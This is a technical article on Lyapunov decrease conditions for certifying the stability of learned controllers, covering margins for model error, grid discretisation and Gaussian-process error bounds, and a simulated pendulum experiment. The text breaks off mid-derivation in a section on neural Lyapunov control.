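# Lyapunov decrease conditions for learned controllers: the effect of model error and discretisation

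## Lyapunov functions, learned controllers and the three errors in the check

In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a tool for proving that a system settles at a desired state. The function is zero at that state and positive everywhere else, and its value falls as the system moves. Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician, introduced the method in his 1892 thesis. Mechanical energy is the usual example. A pendulum with friction loses energy and never regains it, so it eventually hangs still. Lyapunov saw that any function with the right properties gives the same proof, even if it isn't a physical energy.

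Researchers now apply the method to controllers learned from data or in simulation, many of them neural networks. The proof rests on one inequality, the decrease condition, which must hold at every state in some region. In practice, engineers can't check this condition directly, because they have only an imperfect model of the system, a computer can test the inequality at only finitely many states, and a digital controller acts only at intervals. Each of these limits introduces an error, so the check must require V to fall by at least a positive amount, called the margin.

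### Learned controllers and stability

A feedback controller works in a loop. In the satellite example from the European Space Agency's introduction *Control Systems*, sensors measure where the satellite points and a computer continually adjusts the actuators to keep the pointing error small. The rule that turns a measurement into an adjustment is the policy, written π. If x is the state (for a satellite, its orientation and rotation rates), the policy chooses the input u = π(x), and the system moves to the next state f(x, π(x)), where f is the true one-step map.

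Engineers traditionally derived π from equations, but for a learned controller, a training algorithm sets the parameters of π. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, and changes the policy to increase a numerical reward or, equivalently, reduce a cost. *LeLaR* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a satellite attitude controller entirely in simulation, then ran it in orbit on InnoCube, a nanosatellite launched in January 2025.

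Training produces a record of a controller's performance. Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, trained a network of 75,273 parameters to dock one spacecraft with another. In simulation, it achieved capture in 78.7% of episodes. A classical controller achieved capture every time but broke operational limits on 33.1% of steps, and the network's overall violation rate was a third of that controller's. These figures help in choosing between the two, but they don't show from which starting positions the network will always succeed, and running more episodes wouldn't either. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, argue more generally that testing alone cannot provide guarantees for safety-critical uses.

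The guarantee is stability. Suppose the target state is the origin, x = 0, and is an equilibrium, so a system that starts there stays there. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the standard definitions. The equilibrium is stable if the state stays as close to it as we like, for all time, provided it starts close enough. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is stable and states that start close enough converge to it.

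A policy with the best possible reward can be unstable, even when the model is perfect and the optimisation exact. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, discuss an example small enough to work by hand. The state x is a single number that doubles at each step unless the controller acts, so the next state is 2x + u, where u is the control input. The cost of each step is x² + u², which penalises both distance from zero and control effort. The policy minimises the sum of all future costs, with the cost k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The optimal policy has a closed formula, and it drives the state to zero only when γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.9 it shrinks the state to 0.42 times its previous value at each step. At γ = 0.2 the factor is 1.38, so the state grows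 by 38% a step indefinitely.

The reason is that control effort is penalised immediately while its benefit comes later, and a small γ gives later costs almost no weight. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) makes the same point for continuous time, where discounting the future too quickly makes the policy myopic. Raising γ can also destabilise a system, though. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) give a two-dimensional system that is stable without control. The optimal policy keeps it stable for γ below 0.02 and above 0.12, but destabilises it in between.

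For linear systems like these, an engineer can determine stability by computing the eigenvalues of a matrix. With a neural network in the loop, that method works only in a small neighbourhood of the target, so engineers use Lyapunov functions for larger regions.

### The decrease condition on a sublevel set

Let V be a continuous function that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. For a number c > 0, the sublevel set of V is the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c. Suppose that this set is bounded, that the map from x to f(x, π(x)) is continuous, and that

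V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x)

at every state x in the set other than the origin. Then every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it and converges to the origin. A set with this property is a region of attraction. This is the discrete-time Lyapunov theorem, in essentially the form that Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use for learned policies.

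The proof uses each assumption. If a state has V ≤ c, then V is smaller after one step, so it is still at most c and the new state is also in the set. The same argument applies to every later step, so the state never leaves the set.

The state also converges to the origin. The values of V along the trajectory keep falling and cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit ℓ ≥ 0. Suppose ℓ were positive. Then the trajectory would stay in the set of states with V between ℓ and c, which is closed and bounded and does not contain the origin. The one-step drop V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) is continuous and positive on this set, so it has a minimum m > 0. V would then fall by at least m at every step and pass below ℓ after finitely many steps, which is a contradiction. So V tends to zero, and the state tends to the origin. Without continuity, the drops could shrink towards zero while V approached a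 positive limit.

The choice of a sublevel set matters because a decrease in V does not guarantee that the state stays in a region of another shape, such as a box. Take V = x₁² + 100x₂² and suppose V decreases from every state in the box where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The system may still jump from (0.9, 0.9), where V is 81.8, to (5, 0), where V is only 25. This new state is outside the box, where the decrease condition has not been checked. A state in the sublevel set V ≤ 1, which fits in the box, cannot leave that set because V would have to increase. The verification software used by Li and colleagues works on boxes, so they also require that from every state in the part of the sublevel set inside the box, the next state is in the box too.

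The sublevel set must also be bounded. With one state variable, let V = x²/(1 + x⁴), which rises from zero at x = 0 to a peak at |x| = 1 and then falls back towards zero as |x| grows. The sublevel set V ≤ 0.3 contains the states with |x| below about 0.58 and those with |x| above about 1.73. Suppose the system halves the small states and doubles the large ones at each step. Then V decreases at every non-zero state in the set, but all the large states diverge to infinity.

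The theorem lets us establish convergence, which concerns infinitely many future steps, by checking a decrease condition on a single step. This requires finding a suitable V, and the one-step inequality must hold at every state of the set for the real f.

### The margin for model error

The real f is not available. What engineers have is a model f̂, either derived from physics or fitted to data, and at best a bound ε on its one-step error:

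‖f(x, π(x)) − f̂(x, π(x))‖ ≤ ε.

How much an error in the next state changes V depends on how steep V is. V has Lipschitz constant L_V on a region if |V(a) − V(b)| ≤ L_V ‖a − b‖ for all states a and b in the region. Moving the state a distance d within the region then changes V by at most L_V d. For V = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the constant is 2, because |a² − b²| = |a + b| · |a − b| and |a + b| is at most 2.

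Now write the true next value of V as the model's value plus a correction:

V(f(x, π(x))) = V(f̂(x, π(x))) + [V(f(x, π(x))) − V(f̂(x, π(x)))]

The bracket is at most L_V times the distance between the two next states, and that distance is at most ε. Hence

V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ V(f̂(x, π(x))) + L_V ε.

If V falls by more than L_V ε in the model, so that V(f̂(x, π(x))) < V(x) − L_V ε, then V also falls in the real system, because model error changes the next value of V by at most L_V ε. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this step with an error bound ε that varies from state to state and holds with a chosen probability.

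For example, suppose the model under the policy is f̂ = 0.8x, with ε = 0.05, and take V = x² on the interval from −1 to 1. The margin is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. In the model, V falls by x² − 0.64x² = 0.36x², which exceeds 0.1 only when |x| is above about 0.53. Closer to the target, the margin makes the check fail even if the controller works well.

Part of that failure is unavoidable. The error bound allows the system f = 0.8x + 0.05, which comes to rest at x = 0.25, so no method could prove convergence to zero from this information. The rest occurs because the inequality is loose. Direct calculation shows that |x| shrinks in every allowed system whenever |x| > 0.25, so the check rejects states with |x| between 0.25 and 0.53 even though V falls there. The check applies the constant L_V = 2 everywhere, but V is that steep only at the edge of the interval.

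*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) contains a theorem that still gives a weaker guarantee near the target. If the model multiplies V by at most ρ < 1 at each step, the state cannot leave any sublevel set V ≤ α with α ≥ L_V ε/(1 − ρ). Here ρ is 0.64 and the threshold is 0.1/0.36 ≈ 0.28, so the smallest such set is again |x| ≤ 0.53. From anywhere in the interval, the state approaches this neighbourhood and stays around it. This property, called practical stability, means convergence to a small region that shrinks with the error, rather than to the target itself.

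### Two meanings of "discretisation"

Papers on learned controllers use "discretisation", and terms such as "step size", for two unrelated things. Berkenkamp and colleagues use "discretisation" both ways in one paper, for the finite set of states at which they test the decrease condition and for the conversion of a pendulum model from continuous to discrete time. The two quantities need separate symbols.

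The grid radius τ is the largest distance from any state in the region to the nearest tested state. A neural network can satisfy the decrease condition at every sampled point and violate it in between, as *Hyperlyve* (2026) and *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) both warn before turning to formal verification. Because V, f and π all have Lipschitz constants, the violation between tested points is bounded, and a further margin proportional to τ, derived in the next section, covers it. Reducing τ changes only the check, not the controller or the physical system, but it takes much more computing time, because halving the spacing multiplies the number of grid points by 4 in two dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

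The controller's sampling period T is the time between two control updates. Kowal (2026), in *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie*, describes a plasma controller from Princeton that made a decision every 20 milliseconds, so T was 0.02 seconds. Changing T changes the closed-loop system itself and may change whether it is stable.

Physical systems move continuously. Their equations give a rate of change, dx/dt = F(x, u), and no "next state" as such. A digital controller measures x, computes u = π(x), and then holds that input constant until the next update, even though the state has meanwhile moved on. The true one-step map f is what comes out after a time T with u frozen:

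f(x, u) = x + ∫₀ᵀ F(x(s), u) ds,

where x(s) is the state a time s after the update. For most nonlinear systems this integral has no formula. The simplest substitute is the Euler model,

f̂(x, u) = x + T F(x, u),

which treats the rate of change at the start of the period as if it lasted for the whole period.

The system dx/dt = x + u with the policy u = −2x shows how discretisation error grows with the control period T. If the controller updated continuously, the state would obey dx/dt = −x and decay smoothly. If it updates every T and holds u constant between updates, the Euler model predicts a next state of (1 − T)x, while the exact value is (2 − eᵀ)x. At T = 0.1 these are 0.900x and 0.895x, close enough for most purposes. At T = 1 the Euler model predicts that the state reaches zero in one step, but the real state overshoots to −0.72x. Making the period ten times longer increases the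 error about 140-fold, somewhat faster than T². For periods between about 1.1 and 2, the Euler model is stable and the real system is not. A later section covers this kind of failure.

Whether ε has to include an error from T depends on how f̂ was obtained. If f̂ is an Euler model, its distance from the exact map is a model error, and ε has to include it. If f̂ is instead fitted to measured transitions, each recorded one period apart with the input held constant, the data already contain the motion within the period. The model can then have the form of an Euler step without its error. Li and colleagues use this form in an example, where the next state is x plus 0.1 times the output of a neural network. A network trained on real transitions can learn the average rate over the period instead of the rate at its start. The fitted model is valid only for the T at which the data were recorded.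 For both kinds of model, the decrease condition compares V only at successive updates. V may rise between them, so a limit that must hold at every instant, such as a maximum tilt, needs a separate argument.

### What a pass proves, and what a failure does not

A check is sound if it never passes an unstable controller when its assumptions hold. All the margins above are there to make the check sound, but they are pessimistic. The inequality with L_V ε allows for the worst case, in which the model is wrong by the full ε, in the direction in which V rises fastest, at the point where V is steepest. A sound check is therefore usually conservative, meaning that it rejects some stable controllers.

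In the doubling system example of Long and colleagues, the optimal policy is stable for every γ above 1/3, and the simple Lyapunov function V = x² falls at every step throughout that range. An established sufficient test, which looks for a Lyapunov function by solving matrix inequalities, passes only for γ above 0.809. Between these two values, the test fails only because it is conservative.

In reinforcement learning, the value function is an attractive candidate for V. It is the total discounted cost from x onwards under the policy. Without discounting, V(x) equals the cost of the present step plus V at the next state, so V falls by exactly the cost of the step. Berkenkamp and colleagues appeal to this property (their printed inequality points the wrong way, but the property is correct for undiscounted costs). With a discount factor γ, V(x) = cost + γ V(next state), so V falls only where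 the cost of the present step exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). In the two-dimensional example of de Brusse and colleagues, this condition holds from γ = 0.97 upwards, although the closed loop is stable for all γ above 0.12. A weaker condition that they derive holds from γ = 0.30.

An explicit counterexample rules out only the chosen V, and the system may still be stable. With no control, the system of de Brusse and colleagues takes the state (1, 0) to (−0.97, 3.88) and then to (0.94, 0). If V is the squared distance from the origin, it rises from 1 to 16 and then falls to 0.89, so it fails as a Lyapunov function at the first step. But the system is stable, because every two steps multiply the state by 0.94. Adding the squared distance of the next state to V gives a function that decreases at every step.

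Automated verifiers reflect this asymmetry in their output. The software that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Falsified" means that the software found a state at which the stated inequality fails, and "unknown" means that it reached the time limit before the bounds became tight enough. Neither result is evidence that the controller is unstable.

A pass is a proof only if its premises hold. The error bound ε must hold at every state in the region, including states with no data. The largest error on a test set is not such a bound, because the error may be larger elsewhere. Similarly, the steepest slope among sampled points cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant and may fall below it, which would make the margin too small and the check unsound. Overestimating the constant is safe but makes the check more conservative.

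The remaining assumption is that the controller has access to the full state. If the sensors are off by up to e, the control input is off by up to L_π e, where L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. This shifts the next state by up to L_f L_π e, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f, and V by up to L_V L_f L_π e, so measurement error would need its own margin. Most published checks don't include this margin. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (November 2026) still assumes that both the dynamics and the full state are known.

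## A pendulum controller checked on a grid with a Gaussian process model

In practice, a check has to allow for both model error and the gaps between tested states. Berkenkamp and colleagues derived a single inequality that does this, and many later papers on learned controllers reuse it, including work on a flight controller covered in a later section. Their method learns the unknown part of the system from measurements, tests the decrease condition on a grid of states, and uses the result to decide where the system can safely collect more data. They tested it on a simulated pendulum that a neural network has to balance upright.

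### A model with an error bound at every state

We split the true one-step map into two parts, f = h + g. Here h is a model that engineers already have, for example from physics, and g is the error in h. To learn g, we put the system in a state x, apply an input u, measure the next state with some noise, and subtract h(x, u). This gives one noisy value of g at z = (x, u).

A Gaussian process turns a set of such values into a prediction, with an error bar, at every other pair. It is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer specifies it through a kernel k(z, z′), the assumed covariance between the values of g at z and z′. With most common kernels the covariance is high for nearby pairs and fades with distance. After n measurements y₁, …, yₙ, the mean and variance of g at a pair z are

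mean(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(z)

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured pairs, k(z) is the vector of kernel values between z and each measured pair, and s is the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

Suppose k(z, z) = 1 everywhere, s = 0.1, and there is a single measurement, with value 0.5. At the measured pair, the mean is 0.495 and σ is 0.10. At a pair whose covariance with the measured pair is 0.5, the mean is 0.25 and σ is 0.87. Far from the measured pair, the mean approaches 0 and σ approaches 1, as if there were no data.

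The model f̂ is h plus this mean. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that for some number β,

‖f(x, u) − f̂(x, u)‖₁ ≤ β σ(x, u)

with probability at least 1 − δ, at all states, for all inputs and after every update, all at once. The norm is the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute errors of the coordinates, and σ is likewise the sum of the coordinates' standard deviations. So βσ takes the place of the constant ε from the previous section. It is small near the data and large elsewhere.

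No finite data set can bound the error of an arbitrary function, so the value of β depends on an assumption about g. The assumption is that g belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of "bumps" k(zᵢ, ·), and that its norm in this space is at most B. If k(z, z) = 1, a single bump of height 2 has norm 2, and a function with sharp wiggles has a much larger norm. The paper's formula is

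β = B + 4s √(Iₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where Iₙ, the information capacity, is the largest amount of information about g that the measurements up to update n could provide. For common kernels it grows more slowly than n.

### From grid points to every state

Let x be any state in the region and x′ the nearest grid point, so that ‖x − x′‖₁ ≤ τ. We want to show that V falls at x under the true system, but the computer has only evaluated the model at x′. To shorten the formulas, write f(x) for f(x, π(x)) and f̂(x) for f̂(x, π(x)). Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

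V(f(x)) − V(x) = [V(f̂(x′)) − V(x′)] + [V(f(x′)) − V(f̂(x′))] + [V(f(x)) − V(f(x′))] + [V(x′) − V(x)].

The bracket V(f̂(x′)) − V(x′) is the change in V that the computer calculates. The other brackets are errors, and each has a bound:

- V(f(x′)) − V(f̂(x′)) is the effect of model error at the grid point. The two next states differ by at most βσ(x′), so V differs by at most L_V βσ(x′).
- V(f(x)) − V(f(x′)) arises because the system starts from x and not from x′. The states differ by at most τ, and because the policy reacts to the state, the inputs differ by at most L_π τ. In the 1-norm these distances add up to (1 + L_π)τ. The map f stretches this by at most L_f, and V converts it into a difference of at most L_V L_f (1 + L_π)τ.
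- V(x′) − V(x) is the difference in V between the two starting points, at most L_V τ.

Collecting the terms in τ gives

L_Δ = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V,

and therefore

V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ V(f̂(x′)) + L_V βσ(x′) − V(x′) + L_Δ τ.

The right-hand side is negative whenever

V(f̂(x′)) + L_V βσ(x′) < V(x′) − L_Δ τ.

This is the check in Theorem 2 of the paper. If it holds at the grid points, V also decreases at every state between them, and the sublevel set is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. The result is probabilistic only because the model's error bound is; the rest of the argument is deterministic.

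The theorem as printed has a small gap at the edge of the sublevel set. It requires the condition to hold only at grid points in the set V ≤ c, but the grid point nearest to a state just inside the edge may lie just outside. If c is small enough, the set contains no grid point except perhaps the origin, which the paper excludes, so the condition holds trivially even for an unstable system. Testing every grid point with V ≤ c + L_V τ closes the gap, because the nearest grid point to any state in the set satisfies this inequality.

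### A scalar example

Take the system f(x, u) = 1.2x + u with the policy π(x) = −0.7x. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. With the policy, the true closed loop is 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. Let V = |x|, and suppose that the model's mean is exactly right but the engineer knows only that its error is at most ε = 0.01. The grid radius is τ = 0.005.

The constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, so L_Δ = 1 × 1.2 × 1.7 + 1 = 3.04. The total margin is 0.01 + 3.04 × 0.005 = 0.0252. In the model, V falls by 0.5|x|, so the check passes only where |x| is above about 0.050.

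As in the previous section's example, part of this limit is unavoidable, because the true system could be 0.5x + 0.01, which comes to rest at x = 0.02. The remaining distance, from 0.02 to 0.05, is due to the grid, and mostly to the way L_Δ is put together. The true change in V over a step is 0.5|x| − |x| = −0.5|x|, which has Lipschitz constant 0.5. Using 0.5 instead of 3.04 gives a margin of 0.0125 and lowers the threshold to 0.025.

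| How the effect of the grid is bounded | Constant | Check passes for \|x\| above |
|---|---|---|
| Product of separate constants, L_Δ | 3.04 | 0.050 |
| Separate constants for state (1.2) and input (1) | 2.90 | 0.049 |
| Lipschitz constant of the closed loop (0.5), plus L_V | 1.50 | 0.035 |
| Lipschitz constant of the whole change in V | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| No gaps between tested states | 0 | 0.020 |

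The product is so large because Lipschitz constants have no sign. The policy −0.7x cancels most of the instability, while +0.7x would add to it and make the closed loop 1.9x. Both policies have L_π = 0.7, so L_Δ is 3.04 for both. Because the same bound must hold for the destabilising policy, it is loose for the stabilising one. Treating state and input separately barely helps, since the sign is still lost.

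A better constant therefore has to come from the closed loop as a whole. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses a closed-loop constant L and notes only that L ≤ L_f(1 + L_π), so L can be smaller than this bound. The certificate in *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* (2026) also tests the decrease at finitely many samples, but it relies on an assumed Lipschitz constant for the rate of change of V itself, the continuous-time counterpart of the value 0.5 in the example. This is less conservative, but the engineer then has to justify one constant for V, the policy and the unknown dynamics combined, which is harder than justifying a separate constant for each.

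### The number of grid points

In a regular grid with spacing w on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of state variables, the states farthest from any grid point are at the cell centres. They are w/2 away in each coordinate, or dw/2 in the 1-norm. Keeping every state within τ of a grid point in this norm therefore requires a spacing of at most 2τ/d, which takes about d/τ points along each axis and (d/τ)ᵈ in total.

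At τ = 0.005, the grid has 160,000 points for d = 2, about 4 × 10¹¹ for d = 4 and 3 × 10¹⁸ for d = 6. A computer that tests a million points per second would need a fraction of a second for d = 2, nearly five days for d = 4 and about 95,000 years for d = 6. A rigid aircraft or satellite has more than six state variables if we include position, orientation and their rates.

A loose constant L_Δ makes this worse, because the margin depends on the product L_Δ τ. In the scalar example, the constant is about six times larger than necessary, so τ must be about six times smaller for the same margin. If the same factor applied in higher dimensions, the grid would need about 37 times as many points for d = 2 and 1,400 times as many for d = 4.

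The notebook *inverted pendulum* implements an earlier, continuous-time version of the method. It uses a conservative Lipschitz constant and so needs a very fine grid, with τ = 0.002 and about 250,000 points on a small square. Even when the code evaluates the true dynamics, with no model error, the margin for the grid means that it finds only part of the largest safe sublevel set. The set it finds approaches the largest one only as the grid becomes finer.

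Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that the check need not run in real time, since the system can keep using the last certified policy indefinitely. For larger systems they suggest an adaptive grid, with large cells where V falls by a lot and small ones where it falls by little. In the scalar example, V falls by 0.5 at x = 1, which is enough to cover a cell of radius 0.16. With cells as large as the check allows, about 11 points on each side of the target cover the states between 0.05 and 1, compared with 95 on the uniform grid. Even with an adaptive grid, the number of cells still grows exponentially with d.

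### Learning without leaving the region

The check also shows where experiments are safe. In a certified sublevel set, the current policy brings the system back from every state, so the system can try an unfamiliar input there as long as the next state is still in the set. The practical algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Adjust the policy by gradient descent to lower the predicted long-term cost. An extra term in the objective penalises policies that come close to failing the check.
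2. Find the largest c for which every grid point in the set V ≤ c passes the check.
3. Collect the state–input pairs in this set for which V(f̂) + L_V βσ ≤ c. From these pairs the next state is in the set even in the worst case.
4. Pick the pair with the greatest uncertainty, drive the system to that state, apply the input and measure the next state.
5. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

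The requirement in step 3 is weaker than the decrease condition. An experimental input may raise V, provided V does not exceed c, because the policy can take over again at the next step. The new measurement reduces σ, so more grid points can pass and the certified region can grow. If a policy update makes the region smaller, the algorithm can return to the previous policy, which is still certified.

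The paper proves a safe-exploration theorem for an idealised version of this algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified set is inside the true region of attraction, and no experiment takes the system out of that region. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm has also explored at least as much as a hypothetical algorithm that starts from the same safe set and is given V at the next state, to a chosen accuracy, wherever it has already explored.

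The number of measurements in the theorem grows with the number of state–input pairs on the grid, so it is far too large to be practical. The theorem also assumes that the system can reach any state in the certified set to take a measurement there. The idealised algorithm needs the policy with the largest possible certified region, and computing that policy is intractable. The practical version therefore keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

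These results depend on the chosen V. A region of attraction may have a complicated shape, and the method can certify only the parts that fit inside a sublevel set of V. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) trained a neural network as V so that its sublevel sets adapt to the shape of the largest safe region. They also tested their method on a simulated pendulum.

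### The simulated pendulum

The experiment uses a pendulum that stands upright on a pivot, with a motor that applies a limited torque. In the published code, *safe_learning*, the pendulum is 0.5 m long and has a mass of 0.15 kg and some friction. The prior model h is a linearised version with a mass of 0.1 kg and no friction. The motor is just strong enough to hold the pendulum at 30 degrees from vertical, so a pendulum at rest beyond that angle falls whatever the controller does.

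The initial policy π₀ is optimal for a model with too little mass, so it applies too little torque and stabilises the real pendulum only from a small region. The policy to be learned is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. For V, the algorithm uses the estimated long-term cost of this policy, with a discount factor of 0.98. As the previous section explained, a discounted cost need not decrease everywhere. This doesn't make the method unsound, because the check fails wherever V doesn't decrease, and the certified region is then smaller.

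The Gaussian process learns from measured one-step transitions, so the margin βσ covers error from discretisation in time as well as from the wrong mass and friction. The grid has 2,001 × 1,501 points, about three million, with a spacing w of 0.002 in scaled units. The code sets τ to w, which is correct for two state variables because the radius dw/2 then equals w. With four variables, the radius would be 2w.

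The algorithm collected 50 data points in five rounds of ten. By the end, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and was still inside the true region of attraction, which could be computed using the simulator. The learned policy also controlled the pendulum much better than π₀ did. According to the paper, the pendulum never fell during learning.

This result shows that the method can work when its constants are right, but not that an engineer could find those constants. The code computes the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics from the true pendulum, linearised at the upright position. It also sets part of the kernel's scale from the squared difference between the true and the wrong linear models. Someone with a real pendulum would not know either number. The code also gets each measurement by evaluating the true equations at the chosen state and input, so it never simulates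 how the pendulum reaches that state. The claim that the pendulum did not fall therefore rests on the choice of safe pairs and on the theorem, not on a continuous run.

### Local Lipschitz constants

The experiment's check uses local Lipschitz constants of V instead of one constant for the whole region. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that this does not affect the guarantees and greatly speeds up exploration. In the previous section's example with f̂ = 0.8x, ε = 0.05 and V = x², the check with a global constant failed for |x| below 0.53. If we replace that constant with the steepness of V around the next state, the margin becomes 0.05 × (1.6|x| + 0.05), and the check passes for every |x| above 0.25, which is the unavoidable limit.

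The guarantee holds only if each constant is valid where the derivation uses it. The derivation uses L_V around the current state to bound V(x′) − V(x), but around the next state for the two terms that compare next states. The documentation page *safe_learning.Lyapunov* requires local constants to hold within a radius τ of each grid point, and the function that computes the grid margin takes only current states as input. Using constants from the current state alone is usually harmless if V is bowl-shaped, because the next state is lower, where V is flatter. If V has a steep section near the target, the margin could be too small.

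The constant for the dynamics has a similar weakness. In the 1-norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear map is the largest column sum of the absolute values of its matrix entries. The code uses the largest single absolute value instead, which can be too small by a factor of up to two when there are two state variables. The policy does not have this problem, because the experiment uses a conservative estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant.

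### The assumed safe set around the target

The check can never pass near the target, however good the controller is. Some grid point lies within τ of the origin, and V at that point is at most L_V τ, which is at most L_Δ τ. Passing there would therefore require V(f̂) + L_V βσ to be negative, but both terms are nonnegative.

The method therefore assumes that the initial policy π₀ already stabilises the system from a small set of states around the target. It counts grid points in this set as having passed the check. The check then shows that V decreases until the state enters the set, after which the method relies on the assumption.

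In the theory, the assumption covers pairs of a state and the input that π₀ chooses there, so a new policy keeps the certificate only if it uses the same inputs as π₀ at every grid point that cannot pass the check on its own. The code is less strict because its initial set is an array of states "known to be safe a priori", which it does not check again when the policy changes. In the pendulum experiment, these are the states where a quadratic function is at most 0.5% of its largest value on the grid. They form an ellipse about 7% as wide as the ellipse through the point where the function is largest.

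Inside this ellipse, the neural network replaces π₀, and the check does not cover the network there. It might push the pendulum away from upright or leave it in a small oscillation without changing the result of the check. Switching back to π₀ inside the ellipse would restore the stability argument. Other methods, described in a later section, prove stability near the equilibrium directly.

### A fixed β of 2

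The experiment departs most seriously from the theory in its error bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical intervals too conservative for efficient learning, so they fixed β at 2. As they note, the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but not jointly over all states.

The difference matters because a region of attraction requires the decrease condition to hold at every state. If the Gaussian process describes g correctly, a value of g lies within two standard deviations of the mean with a probability of about 95%. For 50 independent values, the probability that all of them do is about 10%. The values at the three million grid points are far from independent, since errors at neighbouring points are nearly equal. The probability for the whole grid is therefore hard to state, but it is not 95%, and the theorem no longer gives a value for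 it.

The paper's formula for β multiplies the square root by the noise level s, which makes β too small when the noise is low. Suppose g is zero, so that B = 0, and there is one measurement with s = 0.001 and a kernel with k(z, z) = 1. At the measured pair, the error of the mean and σ are both around 0.001, so 95% confidence requires β of about 2, but the formula gives 0.013.

A newer formula in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* has no such factor. In the notation used here, with d state variables, the multiplier of σ is

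B + √(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(d/δ)).

An engineer can compute the determinant from the collected data, without a bound on all possible data sets. For the pendulum, with d = 2 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 2.7 before the first measurement and grows from there. A multiplier of 2 is therefore below the value this formula justifies, even if B were zero. The bound may still have held in the experiment, because the formula is sufficient but not necessary.

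Experiments with SafeOpt, a related algorithm that tunes controller parameters and uses a Gaussian process to avoid unsafe settings, show that the risk is real. SafeOpt implementations also fix β at 2, 3 or 4. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports a test with 100 random functions of RKHS norm 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each function. With β = 2, the true function left the error band somewhere for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely between functions. In a further test on one such function, 2,862 of 10,000 SafeOpt runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

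These rates don't apply to the pendulum. With a norm of 10, the theory requires β to be at least 10, so failures at β = 2 are unsurprising. The model also had data from only a quarter of the test interval. But someone who fixes β at 2 for a real system usually can't tell whether the norm is 1 or 10.

The correct formula doesn't solve this problem, because it contains B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently can't derive a bound on the RKHS norm from what they typically know. They also report that an invalid bound leads to significant safety violations. One response is to estimate the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes a method that deliberately overestimates the norm, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

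Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety on a known Lipschitz constant and a known bound e on the noise. Applied to the one-step map, this approach gives an error bound without any β. If a measurement at the pair z₁ gave the next state y, then at any other pair z

‖f(z) − y‖ ≤ L_f ‖z − z₁‖ + e.

The grid theorem already assumes L_f, so the only new assumption is that the noise is bounded. Engineers can often obtain a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation, but they can rarely obtain an RKHS norm this way. However, the bound grows at the full rate L_f with distance from the data, so the check needs a measurement close to every state it is supposed to cover.

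## A neural controller for a system known only from data

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) uses a Lipschitz bound like the one at the end of the previous section to design a controller for a system whose equations are treated as unknown. One neural network learns the dynamics from data, and another learns V and the controller together. A solver for logical formulas over the real numbers then searches for states where V does not fall fast enough. The solver covers every state in the region, so the check needs no grid or grid radius τ. There are still gaps between the data points, and bounding the error of the learned dynamics there requires a Lipschitz constant that the data cannot provide.

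### The decrease condition in continuous time

The method works with the rate of change dx/dt = F(x, u), not with the one-step map f. By the chain rule, V changes along a trajectory at the rate

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · F(x, π(x)),

where ∇V is the gradient, the vector of V's slopes in each coordinate. For dx/dt = −x and V = x², the rate is 2x · (−x) = −2x². The decrease condition becomes dV/dt < 0 at every state in the region other than the target. The sublevel-set argument still works. The condition assumes that the controller updates continuously, so a certificate of this kind doesn't cover any sampling period T.

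### The error budget

Let φ be the network's estimate of F. Take any state–input pair z = (x, u) and the nearest data point z′. The error of φ is known at z′ but not at z, so we split it:

‖F(z) − φ(z)‖ ≤ ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖ + ‖F(z′) − φ(z′)‖ + ‖φ(z′) − φ(z)‖.

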